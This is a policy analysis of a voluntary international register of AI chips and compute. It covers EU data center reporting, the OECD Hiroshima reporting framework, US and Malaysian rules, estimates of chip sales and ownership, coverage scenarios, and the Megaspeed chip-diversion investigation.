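The closest figure to a measure of compute in the EU database is server capacity, the sum of the servers' scores on a standard performance test. Operators have to report it only for servers installed since the regulation took effect. The test suits ordinary processors, but the consultants suspected that it could not measure the performance of servers with graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of AI chip that Nvidia makes. Uptime Institute recommended that operators at least state which measure they use for each kind of server. The list of data that the EU publishes does not include server capacity, even as a national total.

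The consultants judged the data from 77 percent of the reporting data centers reliable. Some operators had entered figures implying that their equipment ran at full power for more than the 8,760 hours in a year.

The averages also look wrong. The average site reported 17,075 kW of installed computing power, but its computing equipment used 15.5 million kilowatt-hours in the year, a steady draw of about 1,765 kW, or a tenth of the installed power. The same calculation with the medians gives 48 percent, which is much more plausible. A few operators probably entered watts as kilowatts or made a similar mistake, which inflated the average. One such entry could badly distort a national total in a compute register, so its staff would need to check large entries individually.

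### Secrecy in the EU database

The Commission and the member states must keep each data center's figures confidential. The public sees totals and averages for each country and for the EU.

*How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) traces the confidentiality clause to Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. The Commission's first draft, from December 2023, already limited publication to aggregated data. Microsoft and DigitalEurope then proposed, in identical wording, an article that would also block freedom of information requests, and the Commission adopted it almost word for word. The Commission says confidentiality was always part of its proposal. Ten legal scholars told the journalists that the clause may violate EU transparency rules or an international treaty on access to environmental information.

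According to people close to the Commission, its officials feared that operators would stop reporting if each site's figures were public. Only about a third of the estimated number of sites reported in the first round, despite the promise of secrecy. Even fewer might have reported without that promise, so the first round does not show whether the officials were right.

Confidentiality concerns also compromised the second round, which covered 2024, according to Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026). The participation rate for that round is unclear. In April 2026, Schmidt and Joyner still put the number of sites that had reported at about 770, or 36 percent. The Netherlands published its data first and more openly than any other member state, which exposed persistent errors.

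Thirty-five members of the European Parliament asked the Commission in May 2026 to delete the clause, but the Commission had signaled that it would keep it largely intact, according to Joyner and Schmidt (2026) in *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*. The Commission has offered a partial concession in a July 2026 draft, which would give each data center above the threshold a public label grading its energy and water efficiency from August 2027. Smaller sites and those under construction could report voluntarily, and defense sites would be exempt. The draft leaves audits to a review due by the end of 2028. It still needed approval from member states and the Parliament when the law firm Linklaters described it in *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026).

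### Voluntary reports by AI companies

The leading voluntary scheme for AI companies came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began under Japan's presidency in 2023. The process produced a code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD opened the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, in which organizations describe how they follow the code. Its questions cover topics such as risk management, incident reporting and information sharing.

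Participation has grown. The OECD lists 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026, as of November 30. The next table shows which of the better-known AI companies are on that list.

| Company | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Apparently |
| Amazon | Yes | No |
| Cohere | No | Yes |
| Meta, xAI, Nvidia, Mistral AI | No | No |
| Chinese developers | No | No |

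The number of reporting organizations rose by 40 percent, from 25 in 2025 to 35 in 2026. Sixteen of the 2025 reporters (counting Google) reported again, and 19 others joined them. Most of the growth came from organizations with little compute. The 2026 reporters include a Korean preparatory school, the Paris transport operator RATP and several small consultancies. Amazon, one of the world's largest cloud companies, dropped out, so the share of the world's compute held by reporting companies may well have fallen.

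Belfield's plan would start a chip registry with six companies. Three of them, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon and Microsoft, have each sent at least one Hiroshima report. The other three, Meta, Nvidia and TSMC, have sent none, although the scheme asks for much less sensitive information than a chip registry would. Nvidia and TSMC may think a code for AI developers doesn't apply to them, so their absence is only weak evidence about how they would treat a register of their own products.

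Companies that promised to report often had not done so months later. In May 2026 the OECD introduced a simpler version of the form, aimed partly at small companies, and published a list of about 55 organizations that had pledged to use it (OECD, 2026). By the end of November, only about 20 of them had a 2026 report on the OECD's website. Those without one included Amazon, Mistral AI and the Japanese investor SoftBank. The OECD accepts reports at any time, so some may still arrive.

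The OECD's reporting framework does not appear to ask for chip numbers or any other measure of compute. A company could volunteer them, but the OECD publishes each report in full and tells organizations to leave out confidential or proprietary information, so few companies are likely to have included such figures. A compute register that published everything under the company's name would probably also get general descriptions instead of numbers. The OECD also doesn't verify what companies report.

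Meltzer, Mir Teijeiro and colleagues (2026) found that companies that took part benefited internally and externally from documenting their practices. A report on risk management can reassure customers, but a list of chips has less obvious appeal to them, and competitors would read it closely.

### The American proposal for very large clusters

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed to make American companies report every quarter on their largest AI projects. The law firm Sheppard Mullin sets out the thresholds in *Commerce Takes On AI* (2024). A company would have had to report if it did either of the following:

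- trained a model with more than 10^26 computational operations
- had a cluster with network links faster than 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second for AI training

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. The cluster threshold therefore equals the output of about 100,000 H100s, or about 50,000 if the department counted faster 8-bit operations. At 1.25 kW per chip, 100,000 H100s need 125 MW, which is 250 times the EU's threshold of 500 kW.

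The training threshold would have covered some projects that the cluster threshold missed. Suppose a company trains on 50,000 H100s and gets 40 percent of their theoretical 16-bit performance. The cluster performs 2 × 10^19 useful operations per second and reaches 10^26 in 5 million seconds, or about 58 days. The company would have to report the training run even if its cluster was exempt. But a company that rented out the same 50,000 chips to many customers, each with a smaller project, might never have to report the chips.

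After each report, the department would have sent questions about the hardware, plans for the next six months, ownership of the trained models and safety tests. Companies would have had 30 days to answer.

The proposal was based on President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order on his first day in office in January 2025, and the department does not appear to have put the rule into force since, so there is no evidence of how many companies would have complied. A reporting duty that depends on an executive order can easily disappear, even in the country where the largest AI developers are based.

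### Malaysia's permits and planned chip declarations

Malaysia comes closest to a national count of AI chips, starting with exports. In July 2025 (The Star, *Chipping away at DC confidence*, 2025), the government began requiring a permit to export high-performance AI chips of American origin or move them through the country. Exporters must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance, according to The Exchange Asia's *Malaysia Mandates Strategic Trade Permit for US-Origin AI Chip Exports*.

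The permit rule records chips that leave openly, but not those that arrive or stay. It also rests on a "catch-all" provision that applies to exporters who know or reasonably suspect that someone could misuse the goods, which gives smugglers an incentive to claim they suspected nothing.

Malaysia's planned disclosure law would fill part of this gap. On November 12, 2026, amid allegations about the cloud company Megaspeed, trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said that companies planning data centers would have to disclose the operators, the locations, their electricity use and the number of GPUs they bring into the country (Reuters, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). The Digital Ministry expects to put a data center bill before Parliament in 2027, if the government approves it.

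The minister later narrowed the plan. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) quotes him as saying that operators will have to declare only GPUs under US export controls. Malaysia therefore doesn't have to write and update its own list, but the US government decides which chips it counts. If the United States stopped controlling an older model, Malaysia would stop counting new imports of that model, though the chips would be just as capable. The count might never include Chinese-made AI chips, and a narrow reading of "GPU" would also exclude chips such as Google's TPU.

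The ministry did not yet have details of the operators' customers in China. Malaysia had never required operators to disclose them, and most operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients, according to Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research. He added that colocation operators may have little idea who ultimately uses the computing capacity, an obstacle the EU also met. The question became urgent when the US remote-access rule took effect that month. Tan recommended that Malaysia first set up a secure, confidential way to report.

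### Why electricity use cannot replace a chip count

Malaysia hopes to use power consumption to check whether declared chips are in the data center. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* says the idea has some merit but argues that chips' power draw varies in practice and that the plan lacks physical audits.

An example shows how large the error could be. Suppose a data center declares 10,000 chips that need 1.25 kW each at full load, or 12.5 MW in total. It runs them at half load on average, so they draw about 6.25 MW. The operator then secretly ships 4,000 chips abroad and moves their work to the remaining 6,000, which now run at 83 percent load. If power rises in proportion to load, the remaining chips also draw 6.25 MW, and the electricity bill doesn't change.

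Low consumption is also common among honest operators. Choy (2025), in *Data centres consume only about half of declared power capacity*, reported that Malaysian data centers were using less than half of the electricity demand they had declared. The government thought some had applied for more power than they needed. In mixed data centers, exempt chips and ordinary servers would also use electricity, and an operator could use them to make up for the consumption of missing chips.

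Power data would still expose a crude fraud. If a site declared 10,000 chips but drew only enough electricity for 500 at full load, an official would have good reason to visit. Electricity figures can help officials choose which sites to inspect, but inspectors then have to count the chips and check their serial numbers.

### Thresholds and reasons to report

Drafters of a compute register could set the threshold anywhere between the EU's 400 chips and the American proposal's 100,000. A high threshold would leave only a few companies to persuade, most of which already have staff for dealing with governments, but a smuggler or a state could hold tens of thousands of chips without reaching it. A low threshold would bring in thousands of small operators and many colocation sites, which the EU has struggled to get reports from even when the law requires them. For a voluntary register, it seems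 better to start with a high threshold and add smaller owners later.

As chips improve, a fixed performance threshold covers more owners every year, while a fixed power threshold leaves more compute unreported. An exempt 499 kW site can hold more compute with each new generation of chips.

The incentives to report differ more than the thresholds do. EU operators gain little beyond compliance with the law, and Hiroshima participants gain some goodwill. A second American rule from 2024, which the Commerce Department did finalize, offered data centers a more valuable benefit, easier imports of advanced chips. According to Sheppard Mullin, data centers in certain countries could apply for approval as trusted recipients and then import the chips without a separate license for each export. In return, they had to accept security requirements and report every six months.

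The November 2026 licensing rule similarly offers some American companies license exemptions in exchange for reports. A voluntary compute register could work the same way if governments gave participants faster or simpler export approval. This would appeal mainly to companies that buy American chips legally and would do little for buyers in countries that the United States refuses to supply.

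## Which AI chip producers and states would report, and how much compute that covers

Four American companies design nearly 90 percent of new AI compute, and five American companies own more than 70 percent of the existing stock. A register could therefore cover most of the world's compute with reports from fewer than ten companies. If it relied on governments instead, it would miss most compute without the United States, even if a hundred others took part.

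### Yearly sales and installed stock

The most detailed public figures are in *AI Chip Sales*, a database run by Epoch AI, a research institute that follows trends in AI. To convert a chip to H100-equivalents, Epoch divides the chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by an H100's. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

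According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the chip designers Epoch tracks sold more than 10 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and about 20 million in total since 2022. The total is close to the installed stock because few chips sold since 2022 have been retired. The table gives sales in H100-equivalents for the last quarter of 2025, from the data-graphics site Voronoi.

| Designer | Sales, October–December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Share of the five |
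|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 66% |
| Google | 976,000 | 22% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 5% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 3% |

All of these figures are estimates, and Epoch's 90 percent ranges mostly run from about two-thirds to one and a half times the central figure. Epoch estimates that Huawei sold 530,000 H100-equivalents in all of 2025, with a range of 450,000 to 620,000. That range looks too narrow, because the analysts Epoch relies on disagree far more widely. The research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 Huawei AI chips for the year, while the US Commerce Department projected 200,000, though the department may have counted only chips made entirely within China.

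Cambricon, a Chinese designer listed in Shanghai, sold about 110,000 of its main AI chip in 2025. At 0.26 H100-equivalents each, these chips total about 29,000 H100-equivalents, less than Nvidia sold on an average day at the end of that year. Epoch leaves out smaller designers, including Meta, Microsoft, Intel and other Chinese companies such as Baidu and Alibaba. It thinks they make up less than 10 percent of the world's stock.

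Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that quarterly sales have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, and that shipments of Google's TPUs doubled in the third quarter of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. If total sales followed the trend, they would have reached about 9 million H100-equivalents that quarter, and Google's share would still have been about 22 percent.

Ownership is also concentrated. The next table gives the stock at the end of 2025, combining Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) with an Epoch estimate for China in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. The second and last rows are calculated by subtraction.

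| Owner | Stock, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About 5 million | 25% |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | About 9 million | 46% |
| Chinese companies | 1.16 million | Just over 5% |
| Everyone else | About 5 million | About 23% |

Epoch AI found that the five American companies in the first two rows held 63 percent of the stock in early 2024 and 71 percent at the end of 2025. A register could therefore start with these five. This weakens the usual objection to collecting reports from data center operators, which is that thousands of them own AI chips and that is too many to persuade.

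China's share depends on what one counts. The 5 percent leaves out smuggled chips, and adding the median estimate of 660,000 from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) raises it to about 9 percent. Using customs records, Epoch separately puts China's share since 2022 at about 10 percent and the United States' at 72 percent, which leaves 18 percent for all other countries. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts compute that Chinese companies rent abroad and estimates a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

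A register that logged only new transfers from the start of 2026 would miss the 20 million H100-equivalents already sold. If sales grew 2.5 times in 2026, to 25 million, and every transfer were reported, the register would cover 25 of 45 million after one year, or 56 percent of the stock. After a second year of the same growth, it would cover 81 percent.

These shares also depend on the unit. In 2024 Nvidia sold about 960,000 H20s, a slower chip designed for the Chinese market, according to quarterly estimates from Epoch AI. That was equal to 36 percent of its H100 and H200 sales by number of chips, but only 5 percent by compute. H100-equivalents, however, ignore memory, which matters a great deal when a company runs a finished model for its users. Measured by an index that Epoch designed for such work, capacity grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times.

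### Nvidia and AMD

Nvidia already publishes much of the information a simple register would collect, so reporting regular totals by model would take it little extra work. It reports its revenue from AI computing products every quarter. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, and 3 million newer Blackwell chips, excluding shipments to China.

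Naming buyers would hurt Nvidia more. Its largest customers compete with each other in cloud computing, and a quarterly list of purchases would show each of them how fast the others were expanding. Sales figures by country are also sensitive. China accounted for around 15 percent of Nvidia's AI chip sales when exports were legal, and Chinese buyers might prefer a supplier that did not report them. A sudden rise in sales to a small country could also be used in Washington to argue for stricter export controls.

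Nvidia already has to do some of the paperwork a register would require to get export licenses or qualify for an exemption. It would probably agree to report chip totals by model, and perhaps also by country if its government approved, but would refuse to name customers. Nvidia has not joined the Hiroshima reporting scheme, which raises some doubt about whether it would report even the totals.

AMD discloses less, reporting its AI chips together with ordinary server processors. The main definite figure for 2024 is AI chip revenue of more than $5 billion. A public chip count for early 2025 would have revealed weak demand for AMD's MI325X just as sales of Nvidia's Blackwell were rising quickly.

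Intel's record shows how a company can stop volunteering figures. In late 2024 it told investors to expect sales of 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 chips in 2025, each about equal to an H100 on paper. It then appears to have stopped reporting Gaudi revenue separately, and in mid-2025 it disclosed $361 million in write-offs of related inventory. Companies are least willing to publish figures in a quarter like that, which is when a register would most need them. If AMD refused to report, coverage would hardly change directly, because AMD accounts for only 5 percent of sales, but Nvidia might then object to sharing its figures with a competitor that didn't share its own.

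### Chips that their designers keep

Google designs its TPUs with Broadcom, an American chip company that turns the design into a physical layout, orders the chips from TSMC and sells them to Google. Until recently Google kept nearly all of them, using some itself and renting out the rest. A register that counted only sales by a chip's designer would therefore miss most TPUs. If it counted every change of owner, it would record each TPU once, when Broadcom sold it to Google, but only if Broadcom took part. The six companies with which Belfield would start a registry include Google's parent but not Broadcom.

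Amazon's Trainium chips are similar. Epoch estimates that about a million Trainium2 chips were running at two Amazon sites in Indiana and Mississippi at the end of 2025, mostly or entirely for the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic rents the chips rather than buying them.

Omitting Google's and Amazon's own chips would leave out a quarter of the world's stock of AI compute, more than four times what Chinese companies officially own. Google's TPUs came to almost 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million, and Amazon's chips add about 1 million.

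Some designers are now selling these chips to other companies. SemiAnalysis reported that Google would sell TPU systems to outside customers and that Anthropic alone wanted at least a million TPUs. Broadcom's chief executive has since said that shipments of TPUs for Anthropic are increasing, along with custom chips for OpenAI and Meta, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. The TPU sales turn in-house chips into ordinary sales, but the custom chips for OpenAI and Meta are new in-house chips. The safest rule would have designers report each chip when they receive it from the factory or supplier, whether or not they plan to sell it.

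Google has a commercial reason to refuse to report. It doesn't disclose how many TPUs it buys, and a count would help rivals work out its costs and how much capacity it can rent out. Chips for its own American data centers need no export license, so there is no existing report to copy. But its participation in the Hiroshima scheme suggests that it doesn't object to voluntary reporting in general, and it might agree to report a yearly total confidentially.

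A calculated coverage rate for any one company could easily be far off, even when the company reports honestly. In February 2026, when the figure was good for business, Amazon told investors that Trainium2 was fully subscribed, with 1.4 million chips in place. Epoch had earlier estimated 2.5 million. If Amazon had given a register its true figure a month before, staff comparing it with Epoch's estimate would have concluded that Amazon was leaving out 44 percent of its chips. Epoch's estimate for Nvidia was instead too low, at 2.54 million Blackwell chips when Huang's statement implied 3 million.

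### Huawei and Cambricon

Some Chinese companies disclose their chip output. Cambricon's annual report states that it made 127,673 chips of all kinds in 2025 and sold 117,436. AMD and Google publish nothing as exact about their own output. Cambricon's shareholders already get these figures, so sending them to a register would reveal nothing new.

More frequent or detailed sales figures might reveal how much individual customers buy. One customer, which many observers believe to be ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, accounted for 79 percent of Cambricon's revenue in 2024. When a seller depends that heavily on one buyer, its total sales nearly reveal the buyer's purchases.

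Huawei matters far more and has stronger reasons to refuse. Its output shows how well American export controls are working and how many good chips China's factories can produce. American officials would use an accurate number to decide what to restrict next, and could impose further sanctions if it were high. A low number would embarrass the company at home. Epoch estimates that Huawei's large data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center. Huawei would gain little by confirming a gap of that size.

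Huawei might not be free to decide whether to report. China's government has treated advanced chips as a strategic industry, and a company like Huawei would be unlikely to send production data to a foreign body without the government's approval. Chinese producers will therefore most likely not report, except possibly those that already publish their sales. Their absence would currently leave little compute out of the register. Cambricon aimed to produce 500,000 chips in 2026, but even that is only about 130,000 H100-equivalents at the performance of its current chip.

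### What governments would probably do

No government appears to have said whether it would report to a voluntary compute register, so the last column of the table is inferred from how each government has treated similar schemes.

| State or region | Part in the AI chip trade | Relevant record | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Designs most AI chips and hosts most of the compute | Left the UN arms register in 2026 but wants chip reports for its own use | No report to a UN body; might let companies report |
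| China | Large buyer, with its own designers | Reports arms exports, stopped its plutonium reports | Bare totals at most |
| Taiwan | Makes most advanced chips | Cannot report to the UN arms register | Unclear |
| South Korea | Makes much of the memory for AI chips | Missed no arms register report until the one for 2019 | Would report |
| Japan | Supplies chipmaking materials and machines | Reports its plutonium every year; launched the Hiroshima process | Would report |
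| Netherlands | Home of ASML, which makes essential chipmaking machines | Published its data center figures before other EU members | Would report |
| Saudi Arabia, UAE, Qatar | Large and growing buyers | Poor or irregular arms reporting | Would want chips in return |
| Malaysia, Singapore | Data centers and transit trade | Malaysia plans to count imports of some GPUs | Partial reports from Malaysia |

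The US government's position matters most because nearly three-quarters of the compute is in the United States. The government has shown that it wants to know where AI chips go, but its rules direct that information to the Commerce Department. It would probably object less to a register run by companies or close allies than to one at the UN. If it stayed neutral, the large American companies could report without its participation.

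Judging by its arms reporting, China has the opposite preference, and it would have little reason to trust a scheme designed by the United States. In September 2026, the two countries announced a dialogue on AI that could cover chip reporting. But neither government has disclosed any negotiation on a compute register, so the dialogue is not yet a reason to expect Chinese reports.

South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands are the most likely participants, but they would raise participation much more than coverage, because none of them designs or owns a large share of the world's AI chips. If South Korean memory makers reported their shipments of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, the register's staff could check whether the chip designers' totals were plausible. Epoch uses the supply of this memory as one way to judge how many chips its estimates leave out.

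It is harder to predict whether the Gulf states and Malaysia would report. Gulf governments have shown little interest in publishing what arms they buy, and AI data centers are central to their economic plans. But they rely on American approval for their chips, which gives them a reason to cooperate that they never had with the arms register. Malaysia's planned GPU declarations would at least give it data to submit.

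### Taiwan's place in a register

TSMC manufactures the AI chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, mostly in Taiwan. Taiwan has not had a seat at the UN since 1971, when the General Assembly recognized the government in Beijing as China's only representative. Taiwan exports the most AI chips, but it could not report them to a register modelled on the UN's arms register.

Importing states could fill part of the gap by listing chips from Taiwan, but China might then stop reporting, as it did when the United States listed arms exports to Taiwan in the UN arms register. Leaving out where a chip was made would avoid that dispute, but there would be no exporter's figure to compare with the importer's. The United States, the largest importer, is also unlikely to report to a UN body at all.

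Other international bodies have found ways to include Taiwan. It belongs to the World Trade Organization (WTO) as a "separate customs territory", alongside China. The IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites under an agreement that also involves the United States, although Taiwan is not an IAEA member. A new register outside the UN could copy the WTO's wording, but China would need to accept it at the start. China had strong reasons to accept that wording when it was trying to join the WTO, but it has no comparable reason to want a compute register.

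Company reports would avoid the question of statehood, because TSMC could report how many chips it finished for each designer without naming any government. The obstacle is customer confidentiality, since one TSMC report would reveal the output of nearly all the large American designers. Outsiders already guess at these numbers. In early 2025, the bank Morgan Stanley used TSMC's allocation of packaging capacity to forecast about 1.1 million Trainium2 chips for that year, which fits reasonably well with the total Amazon later disclosed.

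If the American designers report their own chips, the register doesn't need an entry from Taiwan. Without one, it would lose only the chance to check the designers' figures against the factory's. Taiwan's exclusion would severely weaken a register of states but do little harm to a register of companies, which is a strong reason to prefer a register of companies.

### Three coverage scenarios

The scenarios below all use sales for the last quarter of 2025, when the five designers in the first table sold 4.515 million H100-equivalents. They assume that the designers Epoch leaves out account for a tenth of the real total, which is Epoch's upper limit for their share of the stock. That makes the total 4.515 ÷ 0.9, or 5.02 million. The scenarios also assume that every participant reports completely.

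If all five large producers report every chip, coverage is 4.515 ÷ 5.02, or 90 percent.

If Huawei does not report, the reported total is 4.515 − 0.132 = 4.383 million, and coverage is 87 percent. Huawei's output is uncertain, but doubling the estimate lowers coverage only to 85 percent.

The third scenario counts only chips that cross a border, so coverage depends on which border is used. Epoch estimates from customs data that 28 percent of the compute sold since 2022 is outside the United States. Applied to this quarter's total of 5.02 million, that share is 1.405 million. Subtracting Huawei's 0.132 million, which never leave China, leaves 1.273 million, or 26 percent of what all the other designers sold. For the four large American producers, 26 percent of 4.383 million is 1.14 million, so coverage is 23 percent of the quarter's total.

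This figure still includes chips that Google and Amazon place in their own foreign data centers. If the rules count only sales to foreign buyers, just Nvidia and AMD would report. They sold 3.186 million chips, and 26 percent of that is 0.83 million, or 17 percent of the total. The estimate assumes that each company sends the same share abroad, so it may overstate or understate the number of in-house chips placed abroad.

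But if the rules count physical shipments, almost all American-designed chips cross a border when they leave Taiwan. Coverage would then return to about 87 percent, minus the chips TSMC makes in its American factories. A rule covering "only chips sold across borders" could therefore cover 17 percent or 87 percent of the same sales.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Coverage of quarterly sales |
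|---|---|
| All five large producers report every chip | 90% |
| Huawei stays out | 87% |
| Participants leave out a tenth of their chips | 81% |
| Google stays out | 71% |
| Nvidia stays out | 31% |
| Only chips placed outside the designer's home country count | 23% |
| Only sales to foreign buyers count | 17% |

The border rule affects coverage most, by up to 73 percentage points, followed by Nvidia's participation, at 59. China's refusal changes it by only 3. If drafters spent years on a compromise that won over Huawei but gave up domestic deliveries, they would lose far more coverage than they gained. China's participation could still be worth having, because a state that worries about China's AI program will want to know about that 3 percent.

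These figures are for new sales. Reports from Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle would cover 71 percent of the installed stock, and these companies could also say where their chips are. Reports from every owner except the Chinese companies would cover about 95 percent, though many smaller owners would probably not bother to report.

Even the 90 percent figure depends on companies reporting honestly, because nobody checks their numbers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical way to verify them. It also warns that the current concentration of chipmaking, on which any such scheme depends, may not last. But ownership became more concentrated in 2024 and 2025, so owners' reports may become more useful if producers' reports become less complete.

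### Making access to chips depend on reporting

Belfield proposes threatening to cut hold-outs off from advanced chips. A government could also use this threat against companies, by refusing to let an AI developer gather large numbers of chips unless it accepted oversight. Belfield argues that few suppliers would have to cooperate, because many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three manufacturers. By comparison, each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear exporters' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide.

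The threat would probably work on buyers in the Gulf, Southeast Asia and Europe, who have no adequate alternative supplier for now. Countries other than the United States and China have received 18 percent of the compute since 2022. At that share, they bought about 1.8 million H100-equivalents in 2025. Even if Huawei had stopped supplying China, its entire output that year, about 0.53 million, would have replaced less than a third of those purchases.

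But such a threat could add at most roughly 18 percent of compute to the register's coverage. American cloud companies own part of that compute and could report it through their head offices. The threat would matter more for tracing diverted chips, because smugglers have sent chips to China through some of these countries.

The other 82 percent can't be reached, or can be reached only by other means. The United States can't cut itself off from chips that its own companies design. It could require those companies to report as a condition of buying or keeping chips in the country, but that would be domestic regulation and would need the support of Congress or the administration. Nvidia sells chips, so it has no purchases to lose, and only pressure on its exports or on the factories that make its chips would affect it.

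American controls already deny China the best chips, so threatening to withhold them has little force left. Huawei also overtook Nvidia as the leading source of China's AI compute during 2025, at least by rated speed. Offering access to chips might work better. In April 2026, when Nvidia was preparing to export its H200 to China, the United States could have asked for reports on where those chips went in exchange for the export licenses. China might well have seen this as foreign inspection of its AI industry and declined.

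Whether the register would still be voluntary depends on what happens to a buyer that doesn't report. If it can apply for the same license on the same terms as before the register existed, and participants only get a faster answer, reporting is a choice that earns a reward. If it can no longer buy chips at all, as under Belfield's full plan, the register has made it worse off and reporting has become a condition of trade. A government could still refuse, just as it can refuse to sign a treaty, but few governments that wanted AI data centers would call that a free choice.

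A middle version could move toward the second group without a rule change. If license officers handled participants' applications in two weeks but took a year over everyone else's, non-participants would in practice lose access to the newest chips. To remain voluntary, a register would need a published time limit for ordinary applications.

Making access to chips conditional on reporting could also bring participation close to 100 percent while making the reports less accurate. A state that gains nothing by reporting can stay silent, but one that must report to obtain chips has a reason to file something, even if it is incomplete or false. Suppliers would have to check reports before shipping more chips, which takes inspectors or location data that a purely voluntary register would not have.

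## AI chips diverted through third countries

Companies that must file reports to get chips may file false ones, as smugglers already do with export papers. People who send AI chips to China through a third country generally name a false end user, re-export the chips after importing them, or resell them to someone the original seller never checked. The first sale can be real in each case, so a voluntary register could accurately record the sale of 1,000 chips to a company in Malaysia even though the chips had since gone on to Shanghai.

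### What Megaspeed bought

The best-known suspected case is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company with data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia. It grew out of the Chinese gaming company 7Road in 2023 and became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Thairath reports that Bloomberg used Malaysian and Indonesian customs data to calculate that Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips, or about 136,000, since its founding. If each chip is counted as one H100, that is 0.7 percent of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. The true share is higher because more than half of the chips were from the faster Blackwell generation.

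A larger figure, $13.3 billion, comes from internal records that Reuters reviewed. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) describes them as 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, covering deposits, loans and data center agreements as well as equipment orders. About $300 million of the total is for cloud contracts between Megaspeed's subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). The $4.6 billion is therefore the better guide to how much hardware the company received.

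### The investigation so far

The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after it found suspicious activity while monitoring chip exports. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) sets out the official timeline. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to the company. In June, American agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. Nvidia stopped selling to the company that month. The Justice Department then took charge of a criminal investigation.

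On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List. American suppliers now need a license to sell to them, and the government usually refuses such requests (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed, the chip firm*). The department cited a significant risk that the companies would divert advanced computing products, according to Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. This does not establish that they had diverted any.

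No prosecutor has charged Megaspeed. The company denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, was also listed. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*.

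Singapore's police found too little evidence that Alice Huang had made false statements when buying servers, but they gave her a stern warning for deliberately giving false information that played down her role in the company. They are still investigating Megaspeed, according to HK01's *美商務部聯手司法部查Megaspeed 澄清調查遭拖延傳聞*.

The Commerce Department took a long time to list Megaspeed, even though it did not need the company's consent. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said other agencies had wanted the listing for months, according to CBS News' *Trump administration adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist after Jensen Huang scandal*. The department had added no companies to the list since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

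Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, says the listing will have almost no effect on Megaspeed's ability to buy Nvidia chips, because TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan and the department left out a clause that would have extended the listing to foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* disagrees, because a separate American rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made.

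### The entries a register would have held

Nvidia's reports would have shown only part of Megaspeed's purchases. Nvidia sells most of its data center chips through distributors, server makers and other partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*. Megaspeed bought many of its servers from Aivres, a California company with ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the United States blacklisted in 2023. For those servers, Nvidia would have reported selling the chips to a server maker, possibly as a domestic sale. Only Aivres or Megaspeed could have reported that the chips went to Southeast Asia.

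Diversion through third countries exposes a serious weakness in a register limited to chip designers. Such a register would cover most of the world's compute and count the chips correctly, but it would assign many of them to the wrong country.

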